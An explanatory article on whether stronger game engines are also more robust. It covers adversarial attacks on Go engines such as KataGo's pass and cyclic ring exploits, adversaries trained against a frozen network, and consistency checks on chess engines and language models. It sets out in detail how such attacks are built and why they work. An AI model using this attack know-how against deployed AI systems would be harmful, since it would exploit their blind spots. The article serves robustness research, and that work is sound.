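KataGo's lead in the policy ranking also depends on the rule that added stones must lie in settled territory. When Lan and colleagues dropped this rule for KataGo on four of the five sets of games, the two-stone policy attack succeeded in every game at the 0.7 threshold. With the rule, it had succeeded in 80% to 100% of games, depending on the set. The researchers did not test the other engines without the rule, but KataGo could at best have tied with them on this measure.

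A different selection of games could also change the success rates a good deal, and perhaps the ranking. With two stones and a 0.7 threshold, the policy attack succeeded on average in 96% of the finals of the LG Cup, a professional tournament, but in only 80% of AlphaGo Master's games against human champions. Master won all 60 of those games, and Lan and colleagues suspected that one-sided games are harder to attack because the winner is obvious and few moves could reverse the result. They tested this by having KataGo play a smaller version of itself. The one-stone policy attack failed in all 20 games when the smaller version had only 5 visits a move, and success rates rose as the smaller version's visits increased. The policy attack also worked on games between weak players, succeeding 87% of the time on games from a popular online server.

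The comparison uses the strength of complete engines but the robustness of their networks without search. People don't normally play against KataGo's network alone, and Lan and colleagues found that KataGo became harder to attack once it had 50 visits. KataGo was the only engine they attacked with search, so it isn't known whether the four engines would keep their robustness ranking if they all used it. They also acknowledge that they had no way to steer an engine into the positions they found.

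Results from actual play suggest a different order. Wang reported that the adversary that scored 3.5% against ELF won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 97% against KataGo, with all three engines playing at superhuman strength. The stronger the engine, the more often it lost, which gives a tau of −1. But this ranking isn't fair either, because the adversary had learned to play against KataGo in particular. A fair test would train a separate adversary against each engine with the same amount of computation.

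### Reducing the reliance on the last move

Lan and colleagues noticed in their examples that policy attacks often worked because the network relied too heavily on the most recent move. KataGo's network receives the locations of the last five moves as part of its input, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. This is useful in ordinary games, since the best move is often a reply to the one just played. But the attack puts its added stones at the end of the move record, so the network receives them as the latest moves. In the example with the white group, KataGo's bare network found the capture once the record showed a particular white stone as the last move.

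This suggested having the network evaluate each position twice, the second time with the move record rearranged so that earlier moves come last, and averaging the two sets of move probabilities. Lan and colleagues tried this fix on the 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games at the 0.5 threshold. The success rate of the one-stone policy attack fell from 84% of games to 58%, and that of the two-stone attack fell from 100% to 89%. Both rates were also lower than for KataGo with 25 visits, although averaging needs only two network evaluations.

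Over 19 games, these drops amount to about five games and two games. Still, the fix is interesting because it made the network more robust without further training or new knowledge of Go. It only removed a misleading cue that rarely does harm in ordinary games. Lan and colleagues give no match results for the averaged network, so it could be slightly stronger or weaker than the original in normal play. If its strength is about the same, then robustness improved on its own, as people who regard the two as separate properties would expect.

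### A stronger program that errs where a weaker one does not

Lan and colleagues also tried their method on NoGo, a variant of Go in which captures are illegal and a player with no legal move loses. NoGo has no human experts to check the examples, so they used a weaker program instead, a traditional tree-search program with 1,000 visits and no neural network. The victim was the bare network of an AlphaZero-style engine, and the examiner was the full engine with 800 visits. The victim won all 1,000 games against the weaker program.

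In 10 of 20 games that the victim had played against itself, the search found a position where the victim made a serious error that the weaker program could recognize, even though a player with that record should seldom make such errors. The attack didn't need the rule about settled territory, and the filter made it about 307 times faster than brute force.

This contrast between strength and robustness is sharper than any in the Go results, because the match record leaves no doubt about which program is stronger. It doesn't show that the weaker program is more robust overall, since the search targeted only the stronger program's errors. A similar search against the weaker program would presumably find many too.

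### Later comparisons

Nobody seems to have repeated the four-engine comparison since 2022, with the same engines or with more. The closest later work on equivalent positions is in chess. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) rotated and mirrored chess positions to find cases where the evaluation changed, but it tested only one engine, Leela Chess Zero. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports both consistency and accuracy for several players, but they are language models judging chess positions. The website for Wang and colleagues' Go project, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the engines that cyclic attacks can beat, but doesn't rank them.

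One later study, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), measures both properties in Go for two networks. It compares a standard convolutional network with a new design meant to take in the whole board more easily. In a convolutional network, each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information about a distant stone has to pass through many layers. The new design replaces some of these layers with transformer blocks, which connect every point directly to every other. Both networks had the same depth and learned from the same million games by strong amateurs.

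The standard design won 53.6% of 2,000 games against four older KataGo networks and the new one won 60.9%, a difference of about 50 Elo points. Ju and colleagues then tested both against the adversary that uses the cyclic attack. They started from 24 recorded games in which a ring had already formed and played each one 30 times. The adversary beat the standard network 70% of the time and the new one 24% of the time.

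The stronger network was also more robust, but with only two networks that would happen half the time by chance. The sizes of the gaps are more informative. A difference of 50 Elo points is modest, while the adversary's success rate fell by about two-thirds, so the new design probably helps with rings much more than with Go in general. An engine could apparently gain most of this robustness without becoming much stronger. However, the adversary had trained against KataGo, and Ju and colleagues did not train a new one against their own network, which may have weaknesses that an adversary trained against KataGo would not exploit.

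## Weak opponents that beat the strongest Go engines

Adding stones to a board can show that an engine misjudges the resulting position, but not that an opponent could reach that position in a game. To test whether an opponent could, Wang and colleagues trained adversaries to play against KataGo in 2022 and 2023. The best adversary lost to a novice but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo plays far above human level.

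### Training against a frozen engine

The attacker may run KataGo's neural network on any position and read the output, but can't see its weights. The network stays fixed, so KataGo doesn't learn from its losses. Both conditions hold for anyone who runs a copy of an open-source or commercial engine. Wang and colleagues also tracked how much computation the adversary used, because an attacker with enough computation could train a better all-round Go player, whose wins would reveal no particular weakness in KataGo.

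The adversary trains much as KataGo does in self-play, but against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learns only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns would teach it to play like KataGo. Its small network starts with random weights and needs about a fiftieth as much computation as KataGo's to evaluate a position.

The tree search is different too. In self-play an engine predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which makes sense when the opponent is itself. The adversary uses KataGo's network for this:

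1. Where the adversary is to move, the search chooses by the usual sum of average value and bonus.
2. Where KataGo is to move, the search draws a move at random from KataGo's policy network, so a move with probability 60% comes up six times in ten.
3. Value estimates from the adversary's own turns then go into the averages that guide later rounds.

An ordinary search assumes good replies, so it rejects any trap that a good player would avoid. The adversary's search instead predicts KataGo's replies, so it can choose a trap that works only on KataGo. Its main inaccuracy is modeling KataGo as playing without search. A more accurate version runs a full KataGo search for every predicted reply, but if KataGo uses 4,096 visits and the adversary 600, a single move could take about 2.5 million network evaluations.

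A new network would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and have no wins to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore began training their strongest adversary, the cyclic adversary, against an early, weak version of KataGo. They switched to a later version each time the adversary won more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest version playing without search, they gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits per move.

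### The pass attack

The first successful adversary was trained against KataGo playing without search. It secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, and scatters a few weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture them but passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The adversary scores its corner, while KataGo gets no points for the empty areas around the scattered stones.

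This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games. Its training took the equivalent of 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move before passing, its value network estimated a better than 99.5% chance of winning and predicted a margin of about 134 points. KataGo then passed and lost by an average of 86 points.

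In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go* (2022), one of the Go players who objected to the scoring described the example game as "a refusal to mark your stones as dead". Wang and colleagues had switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass earlier to suit human opponents, so those features can't explain the result. Their rules also removed dead stones inside groups that would survive even if their owner passed on every turn, but KataGo passed before making its groups that safe. However, KataGo's training mixed many sets of rules, and David Wu estimated that this one made up at most about a fifth of the games. The attack also stops working once KataGo searches 32 positions a move, so it doesn't threaten the engine as people normally run it.

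### How a patch led to the cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had a legal move outside its own completely safe territory. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. In ordinary play, the patched engine scored 46% against the original, which makes it about 30 Elo points weaker. The patch also created a new weakness, because in some positions whichever side plays first in a certain area loses stones there, and the right choice is to pass. The patched engine has to play, and one of the team's other adversaries learned to set up such positions.

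Training the adversary against the patched version went badly at first. In the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a team member recalled that the team had considered cancelling the run and kept it going only because they had idle processors. A few days later, the adversary's win rate jumped.

An expert on the team studied games from different stages of this training. By the middle stage, the adversary was capturing large groups that were short of liberties, but this method failed when KataGo used search. The adversary then came to rely on rings. Towards the end it favoured rings that took more moves to capture, probably so many that KataGo's search didn't look far enough ahead to detect the danger.

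The expert also described one game in detail. The adversary had White, and the patched KataGo had Black and 1,600 visits a move.

1. White's opening moves are poor. Before move 10, KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances is above 90%, and a strong human would also have a large advantage.
2. On move 20, White begins a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead. White plays most of its other stones near the edges and leaves the centre to Black.
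3. On move 74, White starts using the "dead" stones to help surround Black's stones in the top left. Over the next hundred moves or so, Black's stones join into a ring around the small white group, while other white stones close in from outside.
4. Until move 189, Black can save the ring with a straightforward move that someone who had played for a few months might find. Black plays elsewhere, and White's move 189 makes the capture unavoidable.
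5. The game lasts another 109 moves, but Black has lost too much to recover.

In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game. It often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

### Why the network misjudges rings

David Wu's explanation, in a reply to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, is that the network counts a group's liberties by passing totals from stone to stone. If the stones to the east of a given stone have three liberties between them and the stone itself has one, the network passes a total of four to the stone's western neighbour. This works when the group branches like a tree, because each liberty enters each total once. In a ring, the total can travel all the way round to a stone whose liberties it already includes. After two laps, a ring with five liberties would seem to have ten, and the network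 would rate it as very safe.

Wang and colleagues found some support for this. They took positions containing a ring and changed the colour of one or two stones, which broke the ring but barely changed the score and left the best moves the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently. The test confirms that the ring shape causes the error, but not that double counting is the mechanism.

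### Win rates and cost

The cyclic adversary used 600 visits a move. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits a move, and 95.7% against the patched version with the same number of visits. It won all 1,048 games against the patched version without search, and 72% of games against KataGo with 10 million visits a move.

Training the adversary took about 2,200 days of V100 time, at most 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. A version trained with 7.6% of KataGo's training compute won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. Most of the adversary's training compute went to KataGo's searches during the later training games, and the adversary played fewer than 2% as many games as KataGo had. These results are for the strongest well-tested KataGo network of 2022. Later networks were trained on ring positions and can resist this adversary, though not always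 a retrained one.

### A novice beats the adversary

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, beat the cyclic adversary twice. His winning margins were 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to *Human games*, a page from FAR AI, the research organisation behind the project. He also beat the pass adversary twice, by more than 250 points each time. The adversaries were at some disadvantage because their search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than Wang's. The team doubted that modelling him better would have changed the results, because the adversaries also did badly against some other versions of KataGo.

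Two games are a small sample, but the cyclic adversary's results in public play also suggest that it is a weak player. The team ran it on the Go server KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. GNU Go, an old free program, ranks higher there, at 10 or 11 kyu.

KataGo's superiority to professionals is well supported. ELF OpenGo, a weaker engine, won all 20 of its games against four players from the world's top 30. Wang and colleagues used matches between engines to estimate that KataGo with 512 visits would be rated about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the best human at the time. Their estimate assumes that ratings predict results between players who have never met, which isn't true for the adversary. More direct evidence comes from Shin Jin-seo. The Korea Times reported that even after winning his handicap match in 2026,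 he wouldn't say that he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones.

The adversary beat KataGo but lost to a novice, so it must win by exploiting something specific to KataGo. If it won through general skill, the novice would have to be a better player than KataGo.

A player's exploitability is the score that perfect play guarantees minus the player's score against its strongest possible opponent. Every game has a winner under these rules, so perfect play guarantees an average score of 0.5 across both colours. KataGo with 4,096 visits scored 0.027 against the adversary, so its exploitability is at least 0.473, out of a maximum of 0.5. Exploitability therefore barely distinguishes KataGo from one of the worst players in the world, although its match results make it one of the best.

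### Other engines

Wang and colleagues also ran the cyclic adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without further training. A later part of the project, published in 2024, added an engine the team had built around a vision transformer, a type of network first designed for images. *Adversarial policies in Go* puts this engine at about the level of the strongest professionals when it uses 32,768 visits. The table compares the results with those of Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, who learned the method from the adversary's games and played without computer help.

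| Engine | Visits against the adversary | Adversary's wins | Pelrine's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 4,096 | 97.3% | 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on KGS; also won at 100,000 visits |
| Leela Zero | up to 40,000 | 6.1% (8 of 132) | 6 of 9 at 4,096 visits; also won at 100,000 visits |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 3.5% (5 of 142) | none reported |
| Vision-transformer engine | 512 | 2.5% | won at 65,536 visits |

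The adversary's wins are poor evidence that stronger engines are easier to exploit, even setting aside that it trained only against KataGo. The gap between Leela Zero and ELF is only about one standard error, and the engines used very different numbers of visits. At the settings in the table, Leela Zero and ELF usually beat KataGo with 128 visits. Wang and colleagues report no matches against KataGo with 4,096 visits, so even the engines' order of strength is uncertain.

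One experienced Go player, commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, said the adversary does worse against other engines because they may choose different moves before reaching the final positions, which they misjudge as badly as KataGo does. The adversary has memorised sequences that work against the moves KataGo tends to play, and a different reply can make the attack fail even if the engine never detects it. According to this player, the adversary often blunders after reaching a winning position, because KataGo is unlikely to punish the mistake. Human attackers usually close off every escape once they are winning, so their version of the attack should work against more engines.

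Pelrine's results fit that account. Pelrine beat Leela Zero in two-thirds of their games at 4,096 visits, while the adversary beat it in only one game in 16, though Leela Zero had more visits against the adversary. Pelrine did better against the KataGo-based program than against Leela Zero, but with so few games, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Other people have used the method to beat ELF.

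Testing an engine against an adversary that hasn't been retrained to beat it can give misleading results. The original adversary won only 2.5% of its games against the vision-transformer engine, but after further training against that engine it won 78%, even though the engine had 65,536 visits a move instead of 512. Leela Zero and ELF might do just as badly against adversaries trained to beat them, so nobody knows whether they are harder to exploit than KataGo.

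### Stronger and weaker versions of KataGo

Wang and colleagues also trained one adversary against the strongest version of KataGo and another against a clearly weaker version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Each adversary did better against the version it had trained on. The pass adversary followed the same pattern. For much of its training it won more than 90% of its games against both versions, but as it specialised in the stronger one, its win rate against the weaker one fell to about 22%.

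The cyclic adversary did poorly against a very early version of the engine after training against the strongest one. The team's expert doubted that the early version was any better at detecting the danger. It seemed to play more defensive moves when it was far ahead, much as human beginners do, and some of those moves happened to save the group. An engine can therefore survive an attack because of a habit that loses it points in most games.

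The strongest version was more robust than the quarter-trained one, however, against simple hand-written attacks that nobody had trained against either version. One attack plays random legal moves near the edge of the board, and another plays random moves anywhere. Without search or the passing patch, the quarter-trained version lost every game to both. The strongest version did best as White and lost 45% of its games to the edge attack as Black. With the patch, both versions were almost immune.

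These comparisons suggest that strength helps against crude attacks. Against a trained adversary, it matters more which engine the adversary trained on.

### Whether it matters that rings are rare

Wu estimates that doubtful rings occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. Even if KataGo lost all of those games, its rating against equal opponents would fall by less than one Elo point.

Wu's estimate doesn't cover games in which the opponent tries to produce a ring. The expert on Wang's team examined ten games that the cyclic adversary had lost. In all ten, KataGo had built a ring or was one stone short of it, and in four the adversary missed a chance to capture the ring. So against this opponent, a ring or near-ring appears in nearly every game, without any special starting position.

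People can produce rings too. Pelrine places a small group for the engine to surround, encloses the surrounding stones from outside, and fills in their liberties before the engine defends. The attacker also needs enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game. Pelrine lost one of 15 games on KGS because the engine still had enough points to win after the capture. Pelrine later gave the same program nine stones at the start and won. With that advantage, a top professional would beat practically any opponent. According to Son, Shin had told reporters before his match that three stones would put him ahead of KataGo.

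A better argument in KataGo's defense is that its weakness was hard to find. The engine had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. Some programmers knew that networks misjudged ring-shaped groups, but not that an opponent could reliably bring such groups about. One commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* thought that a hundred good players testing a thousand ideas could have found the attack in about ten weeks. Another replied that enthusiasts had used strong open-source engines for roughly six years without finding it, and that people tend to overlook the same bugs, while automated searches find ones that people miss.

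If robustness is measured by how much computation an attacker needs, KataGo was fairly robust to the first person who looked for this weakness but much less robust to later attackers, because they could learn the method from published games.

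## Chess engines: playing strength and consistent evaluation

When KataGo lets an opponent capture a ring of stones, an amateur can see what went wrong. Errors by chess engines are usually harder to recognise, because the best engines judge most positions better than any person. Researchers can still prove that an engine has made an error by giving it two positions that must have the same value. If the engine rates one clearly higher, at least one rating is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

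### Finding errors without knowing the right answer

Suppose an engine gives two equivalent positions the values a and b, and the correct value of both is v. Then

|a − v| + |b − v| ≥ |a − b|

so at least one of the values is off by half the gap or more. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, an engine that answers +0.6 for one position and 0 for the other must be wrong by at least 0.3 somewhere. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing and use it on programs whose correct output nobody knows. Lan and colleagues needed a stronger engine to confirm that their added Go stones were harmless, whereas in chess the rules alone guarantee that certain positions are equivalent.

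Inconsistent evaluations reveal errors, but consistent evaluations are much weaker evidence that an engine is accurate. A program that evaluates every position as a draw is perfectly consistent, and averaging an engine's evaluations over all rotations of the board would make any engine consistent under rotation.

In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr used four checks in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*:

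- Board transformations: in a position without pawns or castling rights, no direction on the board is special, so rotating or reflecting the board leaves the value unchanged.
- Position mirroring: if White and Black swap places, the player to move has the same chances as before.
- Forced moves: when a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the value.
- Recommended moves: after the engine's own choice of best move, its evaluation should stay about the same. Small changes are normal, because the result becomes more certain as the game goes on.

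The researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source AlphaZero-style engine, at 400 visits a move, enough for superhuman play. For board transformations, they generated 200,000 random boards with eight pieces, the same four for each side. Tables of perfect endgame play cover at most seven pieces. Each of the other checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. The table shows the share of positions in which Leela's two evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

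| Check | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large failures are rare, but they still occurred on about 180 of 200,000 boards (0.09%). In one position from a master game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move that allows White to force mate. After that move, Leela estimated Black's chance at zero.

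Failures this rare would hardly affect a rating. If Leela chooses 40 moves in a game and 0.03% of them fail the recommended-move check by more than 0.5, about one game in 80 contains such a failure. Even if every failure turned a win into a loss, Leela's rating would drop by less than 10 Elo points against equal opponents. The rate in Leela's own games may differ, since the positions came from human games.

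The four rates measure slightly different things. The board check compares each position with seven transformed versions and records the largest gap, so it has more chances to find a failure than the other checks, which compare only one pair. After a forced or recommended move, the engine's new search begins one move deeper, so a gap may only mean that the engine needed to search a little further. Rotated and mirrored positions are exactly as difficult as the originals, so a gap between them must come from details that should not affect the evaluation.

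### Searching for the worst failures

Random sampling mostly finds common failures, while an attacker looks for severe ones. Fluri and colleagues therefore also ran a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best existing ones, against Leela with 1,600 visits:

1. It creates 1,000 random boards without pawns and measures how much Leela's evaluation of each changes when the board turns by 180 degrees.
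2. It selects boards with large changes and makes new ones by exchanging pieces between pairs of them.
3. It alters each new board slightly, for instance by moving one piece or by replacing a knight with a bishop on both sides.
4. After at most 20 generations it starts again with fresh boards, until it has examined 50,000.

Random search found gaps above 0.75 in 0.01% of boards, and the genetic algorithm found them in 0.09%, which is the ninefold gain the researchers report. Two repeat runs gave 0.2% and 0.08%. These counts are small, since 0.01% of 50,000 boards is about five. Boards bred from the same ancestors may also expose the same flaw, so the genetic algorithm may not have found nine times as many distinct weaknesses.

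At small thresholds, the genetic algorithm did worse than random search, finding gaps above 0.05 in fewer than 9% of boards, compared with 15%. However, it found many more of the severe failures. An engine's average consistency may therefore be a poor guide to its worst cases, and two engines could rank differently depending on which measure a researcher uses. Fluri and colleagues report the genetic search only for Leela, so researchers can't yet use it to rank engines.

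### Three engines of equal strength

Fluri and colleagues conclude from their chess tests that superhuman engines of different designs vary in consistency, and that this variation does not necessarily match the usual measures of performance. The evidence is in their appendix, which applies the same four checks to Stockfish 15.1. That version could score positions with either a small neural network or an older formula written by chess experts. Stockfish dropped the formula in 2024.

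The researchers first made the engines equally strong by adjusting how many positions each version of Stockfish searched until it scored about half the points against Leela in matches of at least 1,000 games. The neural version needed about 81,000 positions a move and the hand-written one about 4.1 million. They then tested the hand-written version with only 81,000 positions a move. At that setting, the neural version would beat it easily. The table gives the share of evaluations that differed by more than 0.5.

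| Check | Neural, 81,000 positions | Hand-written, 4.1 million positions | Hand-written, 81,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended moves | 1.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Position mirroring | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Forced moves | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Board transformations | 1.8% | 0.4% | 6.9% |

At equal strength, the neural version failed two to five times as often as the hand-written one. This supports a modest form of the claim, that engines with the same playing strength can differ a good deal in consistency. The hand-written version's advantage disappeared when it searched no more than the neural one, so the researchers think the advantage came mainly from the extra search. With equal search, the neural version was much stronger and at least as consistent on all four checks at this threshold. The table contains no case of a stronger engine being less consistent than a weaker one.

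The comparison relies on Stockfish's built-in formula for converting an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, into winning chances. Fluri and colleagues suspect that this formula is poorly calibrated. If it is more accurate for one kind of evaluation than the other, it could account for some of the difference between the two versions.

The problem is worse when comparing Stockfish with Leela. Leela gives a value of +1 or −1 only when it has found a forced win or loss, whereas Stockfish does so once the result seems likely enough. This enlarges the differences between Stockfish's evaluations. Its evaluations changed by more than 0.5 under board transformations about 20 times as often as Leela's, but the researchers warn that this does not show that Leela is more consistent.

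It is safer to compare which checks each engine fails more often. At a threshold of 0.1, Leela failed 6.1% of board transformations but only 0.07% of mirrored positions. Neural Stockfish showed the reverse pattern, failing 5.6% of board transformations and 15.3% of mirrored positions. A stretched evaluation scale would raise both of Stockfish's figures, so it can't easily explain the reversal, though the two checks use different kinds of position. A more likely reason is that AlphaZero-style networks such as Leela's receive the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so swapping the colours changes almost nothing in their input. Leela's consistency on mirrored positions therefore probably comes from how its designers encoded the board, not from its playing strength.

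### Why Stockfish treats mirrored positions differently

Other researchers had reported many such inconsistencies in Stockfish and treated them as possible faults. In 2025, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated those tests and looked for the cause in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*. With the original settings, they got nearly the same results. When White and Black swapped places, about 10% of evaluations differed by more than 100 centipawns and by a large proportion of their size. But many of the test positions were random placements or mating problems, and Stockfish searched only 10 half-moves ahead. Four titled players told the team that this was too shallow for any purpose.

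Martin and colleagues then took 21,000 positions from games on the chess site Lichess and searched 20 half-moves deep. Differences above 30 centipawns between the evaluations of a position and its left-to-right reflection almost disappeared, and the other tests gave similar results. However, in a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish put White ahead by 0.66 pawns at this depth, and put Black ahead by 2.17 when the colours were swapped. The two evaluations agreed when it searched deeper.

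At shallow depth, Stockfish evaluates a position and its reflection differently mainly because of the order in which it considers moves. Its alpha-beta search skips lines based on which ones it has already examined. Until it has better guidance, it tries moves in an arbitrary order that depends on how the program lists the squares, and reflecting the board changes this order.

To test the explanation, Martin and colleagues modified Stockfish so that it considered corresponding moves in the same order on both boards. At a depth of 10, this removed about 95% of the differences on random positions and about two-thirds of those on Lichess positions. At a depth of 20, it completely removed only about 10% of the differences on random positions and 5% on Lichess positions, although it made around half of them small. Many of the largest differences left at that depth arose because Stockfish had found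 a forced mate on one board but not yet on the other.

The researchers call the behaviour a feature, not a bug, because making the move order independent of the board's orientation would take computing time without improving Stockfish's play. If they are right, the change would make Stockfish more consistent but slightly weaker, and its developers have no reason to make it in a program built to win games. This supports the view that robustness and strength are separate properties, but only for a kind of inconsistency that seldom matters in normal use. Fluri and colleagues' tests of neural Stockfish are open to the same criticism, because the engine searches 81,000 positions in less than a tenth of a second.

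### Hard positions and adversarial positions

An engine can also fail on a position that is simply difficult, meaning that any player would need a lot of calculation to solve it. Testing the engine on a near-equivalent position, such as the mirror image, distinguishes hard positions from adversarial ones. The position is hard if the engine needs just as long to solve the mirrored version, and adversarial if the engine solves one version at once and blunders in the other.

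Some of the best recent examples of hard positions come from *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah et al., 2025), in which Google DeepMind researchers trained a model to compose puzzles with a single winning move that looks wrong at first. They scored each puzzle mainly by how deep Stockfish had to search before it settled on the solution. A model trained only to imitate Lichess puzzles produced qualifying positions 0.22% of the time. Further training with this score as a reward raised the rate to 2.5%.

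In one of the puzzles, White gives a check that leaves both rooks undefended, lets Black take them, and wins with the queen and bishop alone. Stockfish takes a moment to find the idea, then confirms that no other move wins. The team was looking for positions that strong engines solve and weak ones don't, so a delay like this isn't a sign of poor robustness. A collection of such puzzles therefore ranks engines by strength almost by design.

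Some of the generated positions were closer to adversarial ones. Because the reward depended on search depth, the model learned to produce positions in which the defender can give meaningless checks. Each check and the reply to it delay the solution by two half-moves, so the engine has to search deeper, but the winning idea is no harder for a person to see. Comparing such a position with a version that lacks the checks would show how much they delay the engine in finding the solution. Feng and colleagues wanted good puzzles and treated these positions as a failure of the reward, so they didn't use them to compare engines.

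### Unfamiliar positions

Engines that learn from examples can have trouble with positions unlike those in their training data, even when nobody designed the positions to defeat them. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network to imitate Stockfish's moves and play without search. They excluded every position with an unusual set of pieces, such as three white queens, from the training data, then tested the network on such positions.

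The network still chose a legal move in about 97% of these positions, but it matched Stockfish's first choice only 30% of the time, compared with 56% on ordinary positions. Its score on puzzles with unusual pieces fell much less, from 70.5% to 67.7%, probably because a puzzle has one move that is clearly better than the rest. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, the network matched Stockfish 2% of the time.

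Full games give a clearer comparison with playing strength. The network played a tournament against Stockfish levels 0 to 4, which are deliberately weakened. In standard chess it finished third of six, ahead of levels 0, 1 and 2. In Chess960, which shuffles the back-rank pieces before the game, it finished fifth, ahead of only level 0. Its Elo rating relative to these opponents was about 240 points lower in Chess960 than in standard chess. The network depends more on patterns it has seen before than Stockfish does, because Stockfish works out its moves afresh in either game.

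Mészáros and colleagues found almost no such drop on Lichess, where the network was rated above 48.5% of players in standard chess and 42.9% in Chess960. They suggest that human opponents also lose the help of memorised openings. The network's weakness was therefore much less visible against opponents who shared it, which makes it harder to infer robustness from ordinary results.

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) ran a similar test on language models, with Leela for comparison. They used 500 well-known opening positions, 500 positions reached by random moves, and 500 with pieces placed at random. They measured how many centipawns each move lost compared with the best move, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000.

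In the opening positions, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost 12 centipawns a move, and Gemini 3 Flash with minimal reasoning lost 14. On boards with randomly placed pieces, GPT-5 lost 299 and Gemini lost 729, partly because more than half of Gemini's moves were illegal. The opening results did not predict this gap. Part of the decline is due to difficulty rather than unfamiliarity, since random positions often contain a decisive tactic. Leela's loss also rose, from 4 centipawns to 54, though it never played an illegal move.

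### Accuracy and stability of language models

None of these experiments ranks more than a few players on both properties. *Beyond Accuracy*, by Hu, Cao and colleagues, compares six language models from late 2025, all since replaced by newer versions. The models estimated the value of chess positions in centipawns, and their accuracy error is the average distance from Stockfish's estimates. Their stability error is the average gap between a model's answers to related positions, for four kinds of change: swapping the colours, reflecting the board, describing the position in words instead of chess notation, and playing one more move. For the extra move, the researchers compared the size of the change in the model's estimate with the size of the change in Stockfish's. They tested 180-degree rotation separately, on boards without pawns, and counted a pair of answers as consistent if they were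 within 300 centipawns of each other.

| Model | Accuracy error | Stability error | Consistent after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 330 | 194 | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 362 | 186 | 2.8% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 394 | 207 | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 443 | 253 | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 595 | 586 | 3.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 736 | 637 | 10.6% |

The accuracy and stability orders differ only in the top two places. They agree on 14 of the 15 pairs of models, so Kendall's tau is 13/15, or about 0.87. Two unrelated orders would agree at least this well only one time in 120. The exact order is still somewhat uncertain because the top four models are close together. When Hu and colleagues counted how often a model's two answers differed by more than a set amount, the order of those four depended on the amount chosen, while Gemini and Grok stayed in the last two places.

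Some of this agreement is automatic, because a model whose estimates contain large random errors will be far from Stockfish and will also give different answers to equivalent positions. A model can be inaccurate but consistent only if it repeats the same error on both versions of a position. Accuracy also doesn't measure playing strength, since the models judged positions but never played a game.

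The order is very different under rotation, where Grok, the least accurate model, had the most consistent answers. Tau between accuracy and consistency after rotation is −0.33. With six models, this could easily be chance, and all six did so badly that the ranking matters less than the failure itself. The models refused to evaluate 1,367 of the rotated positions, nearly always because they judged the positions illegal. In 818 cases, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, although every board had exactly one king of each colour. The models had misread the standard notation, which lists Black's side of the board first, because in most of the rotated positions White's king stood there instead.

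## Whether more search makes an engine more robust as well as stronger

Engines differ in design, training and search, so it is hard to say why one resists an attack that beats another. A simpler comparison takes one engine, keeps its network fixed and raises only the number of visits. This is also the most favourable test for the view that robustness comes with strength. More visits make an engine stronger, and Wang and colleagues point out that an engine with unlimited search would never make a mistake, because it could evaluate every possible continuation. The practical question is how much search it takes to remove a given weakness.

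### How a search can miss the right move

At each step down the tree, an AlphaZero-style search follows the move with the highest score:

score = average value + c × prior × √(visits to the position) / (1 + visits to the move)

The prior is the probability that the policy network gives the move, and c is a constant. An untried move has no average value, so the engine has to assume one. KataGo and Leela Zero take the average value of the current position and subtract a penalty, which grows as the moves already tried account for more of the policy network's probability. An untried move therefore starts with a value below the position's average, and only its bonus can make up the difference.

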